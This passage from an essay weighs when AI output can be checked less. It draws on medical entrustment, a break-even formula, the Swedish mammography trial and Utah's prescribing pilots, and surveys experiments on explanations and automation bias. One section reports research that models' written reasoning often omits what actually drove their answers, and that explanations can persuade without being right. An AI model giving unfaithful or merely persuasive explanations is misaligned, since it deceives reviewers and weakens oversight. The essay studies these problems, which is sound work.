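Level 3 is probably the hardest to transfer, because it depends on the trainee calling for help when he needs it. The manager would first have to test whether the system refers the right leases to her.

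Supervisors make two kinds of entrustment decision. They make the first on the spot, for a particular case. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* gives the example of a supervisor who might let a senior medical student take a history alone from a 29-year-old woman with a cough, but not from a 49-year-old man who also has chest pain. The second kind is formal. According to *Subjectivity in Entrustment Decision-Making in the Clinical Workplace*, a team typically makes it from many observations, and it resembles a licence to practise a single activity. Similarly, an audit firm could approve an AI system for payment dates, while the manager would still send a lease with three contradictory amendments to a human reader.

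Educators also write down what they are entrusting to a trainee. *Developing an entrustable professional activity for providing health education and consultation*, a paper from occupational therapy, describes one such activity in eight parts, including its limitations, the risks if the trainee fails, the evidence for the decision to entrust it, and an expiration date. The expiration date would be particularly useful for software, since a permission could lapse whenever the vendor replaced the model.

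Hospitals, however, do not set a measured threshold. *Ward rounds in internal medicine* reports no known gold standard for deciding when to entrust a task, and its own checklist gave no clear threshold between the five levels. Supervisors also go partly by gut feeling, and their feelings about similar trainees differ. Requiring a measured error rate from an AI system therefore means asking more of it than hospitals ask of trainees. This is partly justified, because the manager has never worked beside the system as a supervisor works beside a trainee.

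Some writers want to extend entrustment to AI. *Generative Language Models in Medical Education* recommends the same graduated approach for tools that teach medical students. A chatbot might be useful for low-stakes practice in taking histories but unsafe as a student's only source of feedback on professional communication. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania's medical school argues that AI needs a licensing framework, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

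### When a check is worth its cost

A simple calculation gives the missing number. Suppose the system gets a fraction *e* of some kind of entry wrong, and each undetected error costs *L*. Checking one entry costs *c* and catches a fraction *d* of the errors. Without a check, the expected loss per entry is *e* × *L*. With a check, the expected loss falls to (1 − *d*) × *e* × *L*, but the firm also pays *c*. Checking is therefore cheaper when

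*d* × *e* × *L* > *c*

and skipping the check saves money only when

*e* < *c* / (*d* × *L*).

Checking an entry that records no renewal option means searching the lease for a missed one. If that takes the manager ten minutes and her time costs $120 an hour, *c* is $20. If a missed option costs $10,000 on average and she would find 60% of them, the limit is 20 / (0.6 × 10,000), or 0.33%, which is one error in 300 entries. The 60% is a guess that experiments on reviewers could improve.

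The manager does not know the true error rate, *e*, so she has to estimate it from a test. The chance that *n* random cases contain no errors is (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*e*. Statisticians therefore use the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the error rate at about 3/*n* after *n* random cases without an error. To get the bound down to 0.33%, she needs about 900 error-free cases.

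That is much more evidence than she is used to. She reads thirty of the junior's entries, and if all of them are clean, the upper bound on the error rate is about 10%. A clean test on 500 leases would give 0.6%, nearly twice the limit. Good systems will also often fail the test. One with a true error rate of 0.1%, well inside the limit, has only about a 41% chance of getting through 900 cases without a mistake. If it makes one, she can continue the test, but she then needs about 1,420 cases in total with no second error.

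Someone also has to know the right answers for the test cases. If the manager counts only the errors she notices in ordinary review, and she notices 60% of them, 900 apparently clean cases put the upper bound on the error rate at 0.56%. She would need about 1,500 such cases, or 900 whose answers the firm had established more carefully, perhaps by having two people read each lease. Either way, the test leases have to resemble the ones she will later leave unchecked.

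### Three tasks in the same lease

The limit varies by task, even within one lease. The costs and losses below are invented, and in each row a check is assumed to catch 60% of errors.

| Task | Cost of one check | Loss from an undetected error | Error rate below which skipping saves money | Error-free cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a payment date | $2 | $400 | 0.83% | 360 |
| Recording that a lease has no renewal option | $20 | $10,000 | 0.33% | 900 |
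| Judging whether the company will renew a large lease | $300 | $250,000 | 0.20% | 1,500 |

The manager could gather the evidence on payment dates from this one client, whose leases contain 1,000 of them. She could not do the same for missing options. If the system records no option in 400 leases, checking them all still leaves her 500 short, so the firm would have to pool results from several audits. The judgment about renewal has no known answer to check against. The company may not decide for years, and its decision will not settle whether the earlier judgment was reasonable. On these figures she might move the system to level 4 for payment dates, keep it at level 2 for renewal options and make the judgment about renewal herself.

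The calculation also gives the cost of following the strict view, which requires comparing every payment date with its contract. One error in 3,000 tested dates gives an upper bound of about 0.16% on the error rate. Even at that rate, comparing all 1,000 dates would cost $2,000 and prevent less than $400 of loss.

### Whose loss counts

The rule can be used to decide when a check is worth its cost, but not whether the people who bear the remaining loss should have to accept it. At an error rate of 0.33%, the 400 entries without an option would contain 1.3 missed options on average, with an expected loss of about $13,300. Checking them all would cost $8,000 and prevent $8,000 of that loss, so the total cost is the same whether or not anyone checks. But a lender who relies on the accounts would prefer the check, since the firm pays for it and he bears part of the loss.

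A firm that counted only its own losses would stop checking far too early. If it expected to pay a tenth of the damage in claims, it would set *L* at $1,000 and skip the check whenever the error rate was below 3.3%. Counting everyone's losses corrects this, but a regulator might still reasonably insist on an error rate below the break-even point.

Poor reviewers also raise the limit. If *d* is 0.3 instead of 0.6, the limit doubles to 0.67%, because a less effective review is less worth doing. The arithmetic is right, but a firm in this position should try to improve its reviews before abandoning them.

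### A second reader replaced in Sweden

Breast screening offers some of the best evidence that measured performance can justify less human checking. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned women to standard double reading, in which two radiologists look at each mammogram, or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, the software sorted the examinations by risk and gave the radiologists decision support. One radiologist read each examination at low or intermediate risk, and two read each one at high risk, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes.

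The trial's first analysis, of 80,033 women, mainly tested whether this was safe. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives detection rates of 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052), so the analysis supported only the claim that detection had not declined. Radiologists recalled 2.2% of women for further tests with AI and 2.0% without, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

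Later results were stronger. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, along with a 44% drop in radiologists' reading workload. Double reading of 100 examinations takes 200 readings, and a 44% cut leaves 112, so the drop eliminated most of the second readings.

Detection rates do not show how many cancers radiologists missed. Some missed cancers later become known as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear result and before the next screening. The AI group had 12% fewer of these. The trial had set out to show that AI support was not appreciably worse on this measure, and the reduction was not statistically significant, so the result is good evidence that AI support is safe but weak evidence that it reduces interval cancers. The panel concluded that AI-supported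 reading has a role in the future of screening.

The trial supports replacing a second radiologist's reading with the system, but not removing radiologists altogether, since at least one still read every examination. An audit firm that copied the design would have one person read each lease and use the system to choose which leases needed another reader. The firm would have no equivalent of interval cancers to reveal what it had missed. A missed renewal option may never come to light, so the firm would have to check for such errors by carefully rereading a random sample of leases some months later.

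### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's pilot is more ambitious, because its planned later stages let an AI system act before any doctor has looked at the case. Since January 2026, Doctronic has used AI there to process renewals of prescriptions written by a clinician. The patient proves her identity and names the drug. The system then checks the earlier prescription and asks about side effects and changes in her health. It may recommend a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a treatment or change a dose.

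The state first narrowed the task. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes a list of about 190 common maintenance drugs that excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Officials later removed butalbital and flecainide as well. They were trying to keep both *e* and *L* in the decision rule low.

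Supervision is then reduced in phases, depending on results. In the first phase, a licensed physician reviews every renewal before it reaches a pharmacist. In the second, the system may send renewals directly, and the company checks 10% of cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The third phase relies on random sampling. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that Doctronic could originally move to the second phase after 250 prescriptions in total, if it met its benchmarks and the state approved. Now each group of medications needs its own 250. This is sensible, because 250 renewals of blood-pressure pills could otherwise have allowed the system to renew antidepressants without prior review. Even so, 250 cases without an error would give a 95% upper confidence bound of about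 1.2% on the error rate.

In May, the state published results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. The first reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. Physicians considered 31% of the escalations too cautious. Out of 1,000 requests, the system would recommend about 65 renewals that the first physician was not ready to approve and make about 87 escalations that physicians considered too cautious.

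Fierce Healthcare also reported that either the first or a second physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. This figure makes the system look better because the second physician reviewed only cases in which the first had not found the renewal appropriate, so a second opinion could raise the rate but never lower it. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has begun an independent review. Disagreement also does not necessarily mean harm. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated none of its reported disagreements above "minor-to-moderate risk". The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

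The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state in April, complaining that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and called for immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused because a physician was still reviewing every decision, but that is true only of the first phase. The American College of Physicians also objected that a request for a refill may be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. If noticing this is part of the job, the system's record of agreement with physicians on renewals measures only part of its competence. The state concedes in its own memorandum that the system can see which prescriptions pharmacists filled, but not necessarily the patient's full medical record. Missing information matters most in the long-term conditions that the pilot covers.

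Doctronic's terms of service capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. With the same *c* and *d* as in the lease example, a company that could lose no more than $200 on an error, counting only its own loss, would save money by dropping review at any error rate below 17%. In May the office proposed that the cap not apply to renewals in the pilot and that Doctronic delete a clause denying liability for malpractice.

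A doctor still had to approve every recommendation nine months after the pilot's launch, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). The pilot's initial term ran until October 2026, and continuing it requires a new decision by the state. The pilot has therefore produced a record of supervised work, but no evidence yet about what happens when supervision is reduced.

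A second Utah pilot has more explicit criteria. In October 2026, Nolla Health began using AI to prescribe eight topical acne medicines, including to patients who had never had them. Physicians review the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are sent, and review those for the next 400 weekly, after the system has sent them. After that, they check at least 10% each month, as HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), to advance, the system must agree with the physicians at least 95% of the time and miss no "hard stops", which are cases it must pass to a physician because the patient does not qualify for the drug.

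A 95% agreement rate would be poor for a heart drug, but it is easier to defend for creams whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The test for hard stops is less strict than it looks. If ten of the first 100 patients should trigger a hard stop and the system catches all ten, it could still miss up to a quarter of such patients in later use.

### What success on one task tells about the next

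Success at one task predicts success at related tasks less reliably for a model than for a trainee. A trainee who takes a good history from a patient with a cough has probably learned things that will help with chest pain, such as when to press a question and when an answer does not fit. Supervisors count on this, and no hospital watches a trainee take 900 histories before leaving him alone with a patient. *Generative Language Models in Medical Education* warns that a model may pass examination questions and still fail when it meets local protocols, ambiguous histories or incomplete information.

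Nobody could have predicted Doctronic's figure for prescription renewals from its figure for urgent care. Its evidence at launch included a comparison on 500 urgent-care cases, in which the system matched physicians 99.2% of the time, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. On renewals, the first physician agreed with the system 91% of the time. The two comparisons measured different things, so the lower figure does not show that the system is worse at renewals.

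Advocates of entrustment reply that this is why permission should cover only the tested task. Formal entrustment in medicine already works this way, and each Utah agreement covers one company, one product and one defined set of tasks.

The reply is sound, but it requires somebody to decide what counts as one task, and a narrow definition makes entrustment expensive. If success on shop leases is weak evidence of success on warehouse leases, and success on original contracts is weak evidence of success on amended ones, each combination needs its own 900 cases. Ten combinations would need 9,000 cases, which would cost $180,000 to check at $20 each. A broader definition saves money but can hide a weakness. If the system makes no errors on 900 leases, but only twenty of them have a renewal clause in an appendix, the upper bound on its error rate for leases of that kind is still about 14%.

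Even a well-defined task can change after the test. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, has warned of "scope creep", in which vendors change an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first received. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where physicians had found it too cautious. The extra approvals would come from cases that the earlier version had treated as doubtful, and a record built on easier cases is weak evidence of how well the system handles harder ones. The state would have good reason to let the old permission expire and start the count of 250 again.

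## Whether explanations help people catch errors

An explanation can change how long a check takes and how many errors the reviewer catches, which together determine whether the check is worthwhile. If the lease system gave a reason for each entry, the manager might check entries faster, and might catch either more errors or fewer. IESBA's working group would make explainability a condition of reliance, while advocates of entrustment consider only errors.

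Suppose the system writes that lease 412 has no renewal option because clause 14 covers only termination. This explanation may persuade the manager to accept the entry simply because it sounds informed. It may help her judge the entry by leading her to check the clause. Or it may help an investigator who, a year later, traces thirty missed options to the same misreading. Only help in judging the entry gives her a better reason to rely on it today, because a wrong entry can come with an equally persuasive explanation, and the investigation comes too late to correct this year's accounts. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026), a position paper on supervising AI agents, warns about text that looks like an explanation but serves only to win approval, and notes that a supervisor cannot tell the difference from the text alone.

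Researchers can tell whether an explanation helps people judge an AI's answers or mostly persuades them only if some of the answers are wrong. The explanation has helped if people who see it accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who don't. If they accept more of both, it has mostly persuaded them.

### A hypothesis from the early experiments

Early results were mostly discouraging. According to Lumbroso, Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2023 study in JAMA in which Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians recommendations from systematically biased models. The clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. But Vasconcelos and colleagues, also in 2023, found that explanations helped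 people solve mazes.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, tried to account for the difference. They argued that an explanation helps to the extent that it makes the answer easier to verify than to work out. In the maze task, the AI claims that there is a way out and highlights a path. A person can check that path in seconds by following it, even if finding one would have taken a long search.

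Fok and Weld listed 29 results from earlier studies and looked for those in which a person and an AI together did better than either alone. This happened in all five cases in which they judged that the explanation let people verify the answer. It happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence score, so the explanation may have added nothing. Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results had come out, so later experiments are a better test of this pattern.

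A cited lease clause makes an AI system's answer easier to check. If the system records a five-year renewal option and cites clause 22, the manager can read that clause in about a minute instead of spending ten on the whole lease, and its wording largely settles whether the system is right. A highlighted region in a scan helps less. If a system reports a tumour and highlights part of the lung, the radiologist knows where to look, but she still has to judge whether the shadow is a tumour, as she would have without the system. A highlight outside the lung can expose an absurd mistake, but a wrong diagnosis can also come with a highlight in a sensible place.

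Even in the maze, a highlighted path can show that an exit exists but not that there is none, because a path that runs into a wall does not rule out other routes. The lease system has the same problem with "no option" entries, since it has no clause to cite for them.

Checking is worthwhile more often when it costs less. Reading the cited clause costs about $2 of the manager's time, compared with $20 for searching the lease. If nothing else changes, skipping the check saves money only when the error rate is below about 0.03%, rather than 0.33%.

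### Checking facts taken from a document

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the lease review. In it, 162 American adults saw fifteen facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about wildlife conservation, such as a study's location or main finding. They had to mark each fact as correct or incorrect, and on average 30% of the facts were wrong. One group could open the full article. Another saw the three passages that a search program ranked as most relevant, and a third saw only a language model's explanation of the answer. The last two rows of the table follow from the averages Irons and colleagues report.

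| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Right answers accepted | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted | about 26% | about 19% | about 60% |

The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but that measure hides the errors that people with the explanation missed. They accepted almost every right answer, which made up for most of the wrong answers they also accepted. Compared with people who had the full article, they were about 45% faster and caught about 45% fewer errors. A reviewer could get the same result by checking 55% of the entries against the full article and ignoring the rest. People given the passages worked faster than those with the full article and caught at least as many errors.

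This was a hard test for explanations. The researchers had prompted the model to justify every answer, right or wrong, although it sometimes objected instead. They also told participants that a different AI would check the answer, and the people who saw the explanation could not open the article. The three groups were about equally accurate on short facts such as a location, but the explanation reduced accuracy on lists and summaries. Explanations might therefore do little harm when a manager checks payment dates, and more when the manager checks a lease term that the system pieced together from several amendments.

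### Reasons for answers that are hard to check

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, chosen because most people get them wrong. A fictional language model answered half of them correctly. Its answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the model.

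| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Model wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations and sources both made people more likely to agree with the model's right answers. Explanations also made them more likely to agree with its wrong answers, while sources made them less likely to. Sources were clearly better in this experiment, but based on these figures, people would get more final answers right with explanations if the model were right more than about 75% of the time, because there would be few errors to catch. This assumes people would behave the same way with a more accurate model, which the experiment did not test. That possible advantage also matters less to the lease manager, who has to find the system's errors and can read the contract instead of guessing.

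Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Readers could check that claim by dividing one figure by the other. People agreed with the wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent.

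*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested people who could rarely check the answers themselves. The participants were high school graduates, chosen because they knew some science but could seldom solve the problems, which came from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Five groups of 25 people each judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned a small bonus for every correct judgment. People who saw only the answer accepted 61% of the right answers and 53% of the wrong ones. With a one-sided explanation written afterwards, they accepted 75% and 58%. With the model's reasoning trace, the text it generates before answering, they accepted 76% and 55%. People caught the most errors when the explanation gave arguments both for and against the answer, accepting 68% of the right answers and 47% of the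 wrong ones.

Palod and colleagues found that showing people a reasoning trace raised their acceptance of right answers by fifteen points and of wrong answers by only two. This gives only limited support to their conclusion that traces persuade people without informing them. People judged about 60% of answers correctly with either the trace or the two-sided explanation. Each group saw only about a hundred wrong answers, so differences of five or six points could be due to chance.

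Written reasons did much better in an experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Eighty people in four groups each answered ten logic questions from the American law school admission test, with advice from an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right. Those who also saw its written reasoning got 72.5% right, more than the AI did alone. They also corrected 47.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 27.5% for those who saw only the answer. This second result is less secure because the paper gives identical test statistics for accuracy and for corrected errors, which may be a copying mistake.

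The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing picture in a pattern. When 27 people answered in stages, their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer. When they then saw an explanation, their confidence rose but their accuracy did not. In a second puzzle experiment with 100 people, those who read written reasons corrected only 16% of the AI's errors, although the differences between types of support were not statistically significant.

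The contrast mostly fits the verifiability hypothesis, because a reader can check each step of a logical argument against the text of the question, while a verbal explanation about shapes is harder to check. But Fok and Weld had classed the written explanations for logic questions in Bansal's study as ones that readers cannot verify. Cohen and colleagues reused expert explanations from that study, and people who read them got only 55.5% right. Whether a reader can check an explanation seems to depend on how it is written as well as on the task.

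Whether explanations help also depends on the reader. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments by Xu and colleagues on diagnosing skin conditions, in which lay people given AI-written explanations showed more automation bias, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. The lease manager is more like the physicians when she reads English leases and more like the lay people when she reads those under foreign law.

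### Whether better models give more useful reasons

A more accurate model might be expected to give reasons that make its remaining errors easier to find. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested this with a measure they call balanced verifiability. A rater judges each answer twice, once without the model's justification and once with it. The researchers sort the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the rater judged it correctly without the justification. They then calculate the rater's accuracy with the justification in each group and take the plain average of the four:

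*v* = (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃ + *a*₄) / 4

Because the groups are weighted equally, a rater cannot score well just by agreeing with a good model. If the model is right 90% of the time, a rater who accepts every answer will also be right 90% of the time, but she will score only 0.5 because she will misjudge every answer in the two groups where the model is wrong.

Across seven models and five sets of questions, the more accurate models tended to score lower, and most of the drop came from wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues suspect that training on people's preferences makes every justification more fluent, including those for wrong answers. Bringing in other information, such as an outside fact-check, helped, but rewording the justifications or adding statements of confidence did not reliably help.

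Most of the raters were language models, and their verdicts agreed only moderately with those of 19 students. The students judged 83.6% of answers to maths problems correctly without the justification and 80.9% with it. The sample is too small to show that justifications lowered accuracy, but they did not appear to help people who could already do the maths.

### Sources and citations

Under the verifiability hypothesis, citations should be among the most useful explanations, provided that people open them and the sources support the claim, but neither is guaranteed. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When the model was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click them. Some of this gap may exist because more careful people are more likely to click.

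*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) examined research reports by 14 models. For 12 of them, more than 94% of the links worked, but the models' scores for whether the sources supported the specific claims ranged from 24% to 77%. A reader who checks only that a link leads to a relevant page will miss many claims that the source doesn't support.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied readers who did look at the citations. Forty-six physicians in dermatology answered sixteen questions each, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources. They rated whether each source supported that answer and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

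The average hides how much more often physicians gave up a right answer when a citation seemed to support the system's wrong one. When physicians started with the right answer and the system was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the system, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did.

These physicians were not simply careless. In the 144 cases where a citation seemed supportive and only the physician or only the system had started with the right answer, the system was right 121 times. Following it was a good bet, even though the physicians lost fifteen correct answers by doing so. Fok and Weld would call this "strategy-graded" reliance, which is appropriate when the AI is more likely than the person to be right, even if it turns out to be wrong. The experiment cannot prove that the citations changed the physicians' minds, because a physician who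 already found the system's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously.

A lease can mislead the manager in the same way. Clause 22 may clearly grant a renewal option that a later amendment removes. She would open the citation, see that the clause supports the entry, and accept the error. The citation confirms the entry only if she also knows that no later document changes the clause.

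### Showing how unsure the system is

A system can also display its uncertainty so that people check doubtful answers first. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), by Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 192 people answered eight difficult medical questions with help from a language model that was wrong on half of them. They could open links and search the web. Each group saw either an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, shading on uncertain words, or no uncertainty display.

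Shading the words made people agree with the model more often. The other two displays did not, but they lowered people's confidence in their own answers. People who saw a score for each step also searched the web and opened links less often. None of the displays reliably made the final answers more accurate. Because the displays also looked different and used different methods to calculate uncertainty, the amount of detail may not have caused these effects.

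The most worrying result for the lease review is that people searched less. The same model produced the scores and the answers, so a manager who read the scores instead of the contract would have less independent evidence than before, though she might feel she had checked more thoroughly.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the output. It would be unfaithful if, for example, the system wrote that clause 14 rules out renewal but had answered "no option" because most of the other leases had none. Citations can be unfaithful too. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) distinguishes a source that supports a claim from one that the model used to produce it.

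Many users do not make this distinction. In interviews by Kim and colleagues, nine of sixteen people treated ChatGPT's supporting text as at least a partial account of how it had reached its answer. Three participants who knew a lot about language models firmly disagreed.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how often models' written reasoning leaves out something that influenced the answer. They added hints to questions and, when a hint changed a model's answer, checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Newer models are not necessarily better. In September 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become less monitorable, which means roughly that people can learn less about what the model is doing by reading its reasoning. Users may see even less, because the leading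 developers appear to show summaries instead of the reasoning itself, as Palod and colleagues note.

People also misreport their reasons. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but nobody gave its position as a reason. In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most failed to notice the swap, and many gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

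This evidence supports the claim that professions already rely on people who cannot report their own reasoning accurately. It does not show that models and people are equally unreliable, because the experiments measured different things. The manager also usually needs facts, such as whether the junior had the amendment, rather than an explanation of how he thinks, and she can often confirm those facts. To learn the same about the system, she should check a log of the files and pages the software gave the model rather than ask the model.

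For a single entry, faithfulness matters less than whether she can check the reason. If clause 22 grants an option and no amendment removes it, the entry is right however the system reached it. Fok and Weld make the same point about people, who often reach an answer by intuition and justify it afterwards with an argument that others can check. Faithfulness matters more to the investigator. If something other than a misreading of clause 14 caused the system to miss thirty options, rewriting its instructions about that clause will not prevent it from missing more.

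### Explainability as a condition of reliance

The experiments are evidence against making explainability a general condition of reliance. A vendor could meet such a condition with fluent explanations that make reviewers faster and less likely to notice errors. A manager who had explanations for all 1,000 entries might catch fewer errors than one who had only the contracts.

The working group had a stronger case for outputs that nobody can verify in time, such as a forecast of loan defaults. But explanations help least with these outputs, because the right answer depends partly on events that neither people nor the model can predict. Two-sided arguments may help a little, but a bank would learn more by testing the system on past loans with known outcomes.

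Explanations can still be useful as one aid to verification among several. A written reason can direct the manager to something independent to check against, though it verifies nothing by itself. To measure whether it does this, the firm could plant fifty wrong entries among 500, give some reviewers written reasons and others only clause references, and count the errors each group catches per hour.

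For the lease review, she should ask for the clause number, the relevant words and a list of all later amendments. For a "no option" entry, she could ask a separate search program for the passages most likely to mention renewal or extension. If one reads "the tenant may extend", she has found an error in seconds. If none grants an option, the search could still have missed one in unusual wording, so she has weaker evidence than she would get from reading the lease.

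## Whether reviewers catch AI errors as well as human errors

A cited clause or a search program helps the lease manager only if she then notices that the entry is wrong. The comparison between AI and supervised staff depends on her usually noticing, and the earlier calculation of when a check is worth doing used a guess that she would catch 60% of errors. That guess may be too high for both a junior's work and a system's.

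### How often people catch one another's errors

Supervisors' records don't show how many errors they miss. In a teaching hospital, a senior radiologist rereads scans that a trainee has reported and changes the report where she disagrees. If she changes two reports in a hundred, the trainee may have made two errors or four, because nobody counts the ones that both doctors overlooked. An audit firm's review notes also leave out the errors that reviewers missed. To measure what reviewers miss, researchers have to know the right answers independently, and the simplest way to do that is to plant errors in the work under review.

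In a 2008 study, Sara Schroter and colleagues gave 607 reviewers for the British Medical Journal test papers that each contained nine major errors. On the first paper, the reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors, or 29%. Short training made little difference. In software, Jacek Czerwonka and colleagues reported from Microsoft in 2015 that only about 15% of reviewers' comments on code pointed to a possible defect. This suggests that programmers get much of the value of code review from other things, such as learning what their colleagues are building, but it doesn't measure the share of defects that reviewers catch.

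Both figures give reason to doubt that a manager would catch most of the errors made by a junior she knows, though neither figure comes from an audit or applies directly to her situation. A fair test of AI would therefore measure whether she catches a smaller share of the system's errors than of his.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance as rates

Researchers call it over-reliance when a person accepts wrong output, and under-reliance when she rejects right output. Both can be expressed as rates:

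over-reliance rate = wrong outputs accepted / wrong outputs shown

under-reliance rate = right outputs rejected / right outputs shown

Suppose 40 of the 1,000 lease entries are wrong. If the manager accepts 16 of the wrong entries and rejects 48 of the 960 correct ones, her over-reliance rate is 40% and her under-reliance rate is 5%. The share of errors she catches is one minus the over-reliance rate, or 60%. If she accepted every entry, her over-reliance rate would be 100% and her under-reliance rate 0%, so a researcher who reports only one of the rates can make almost any reviewer look good.

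These rates don't account for what the reviewer would have thought without the system. Ten of the 22 experiments examined in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) used a more demanding pair of measures, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each participant answers alone, sees the AI's answer and may then change her own. Relative AI reliance is how often she switches to the AI's answer when she was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often she keeps her answer when she was right at first and the AI was wrong. Ideally both would be 100%.

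In a study by Chanda and colleagues, dermatology physicians switched to the system's right answer in 110 of 171 cases (64.3%) and kept their own right answer when the system contradicted it in 31 of 48 (64.6%). Physicians who always deferred to the system would have scored 100% and 0%, so these physicians were exercising judgment, but they still gave up about a third of the right answers that the system contradicted.

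The lease manager normally opens the system's entry before she has her own answer, so relative self-reliance does not describe her usual work. That limits how much she can learn from this research, because 20 of the 22 experiments asked people to commit to an answer first. Raees and Papangelis also found that 20 of the 22 experiments had novices as participants and that seven only simulated the AI.

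### Professionals who received wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* calls a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating of how suspicious it looked. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly, as *Augmentation or erosion?* reports it.

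| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions did not come from a real product, and radiologists would probably soon stop trusting a deployed one that was wrong 30% of the time.

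Physicians trained to evaluate AI output also did worse when its advice was wrong. In a randomised trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases after twenty hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output. All had the option of consulting recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, but for half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group with error-free recommendations and 76.1% in the other group. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about 29 percentage points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians consulted the recommendations.

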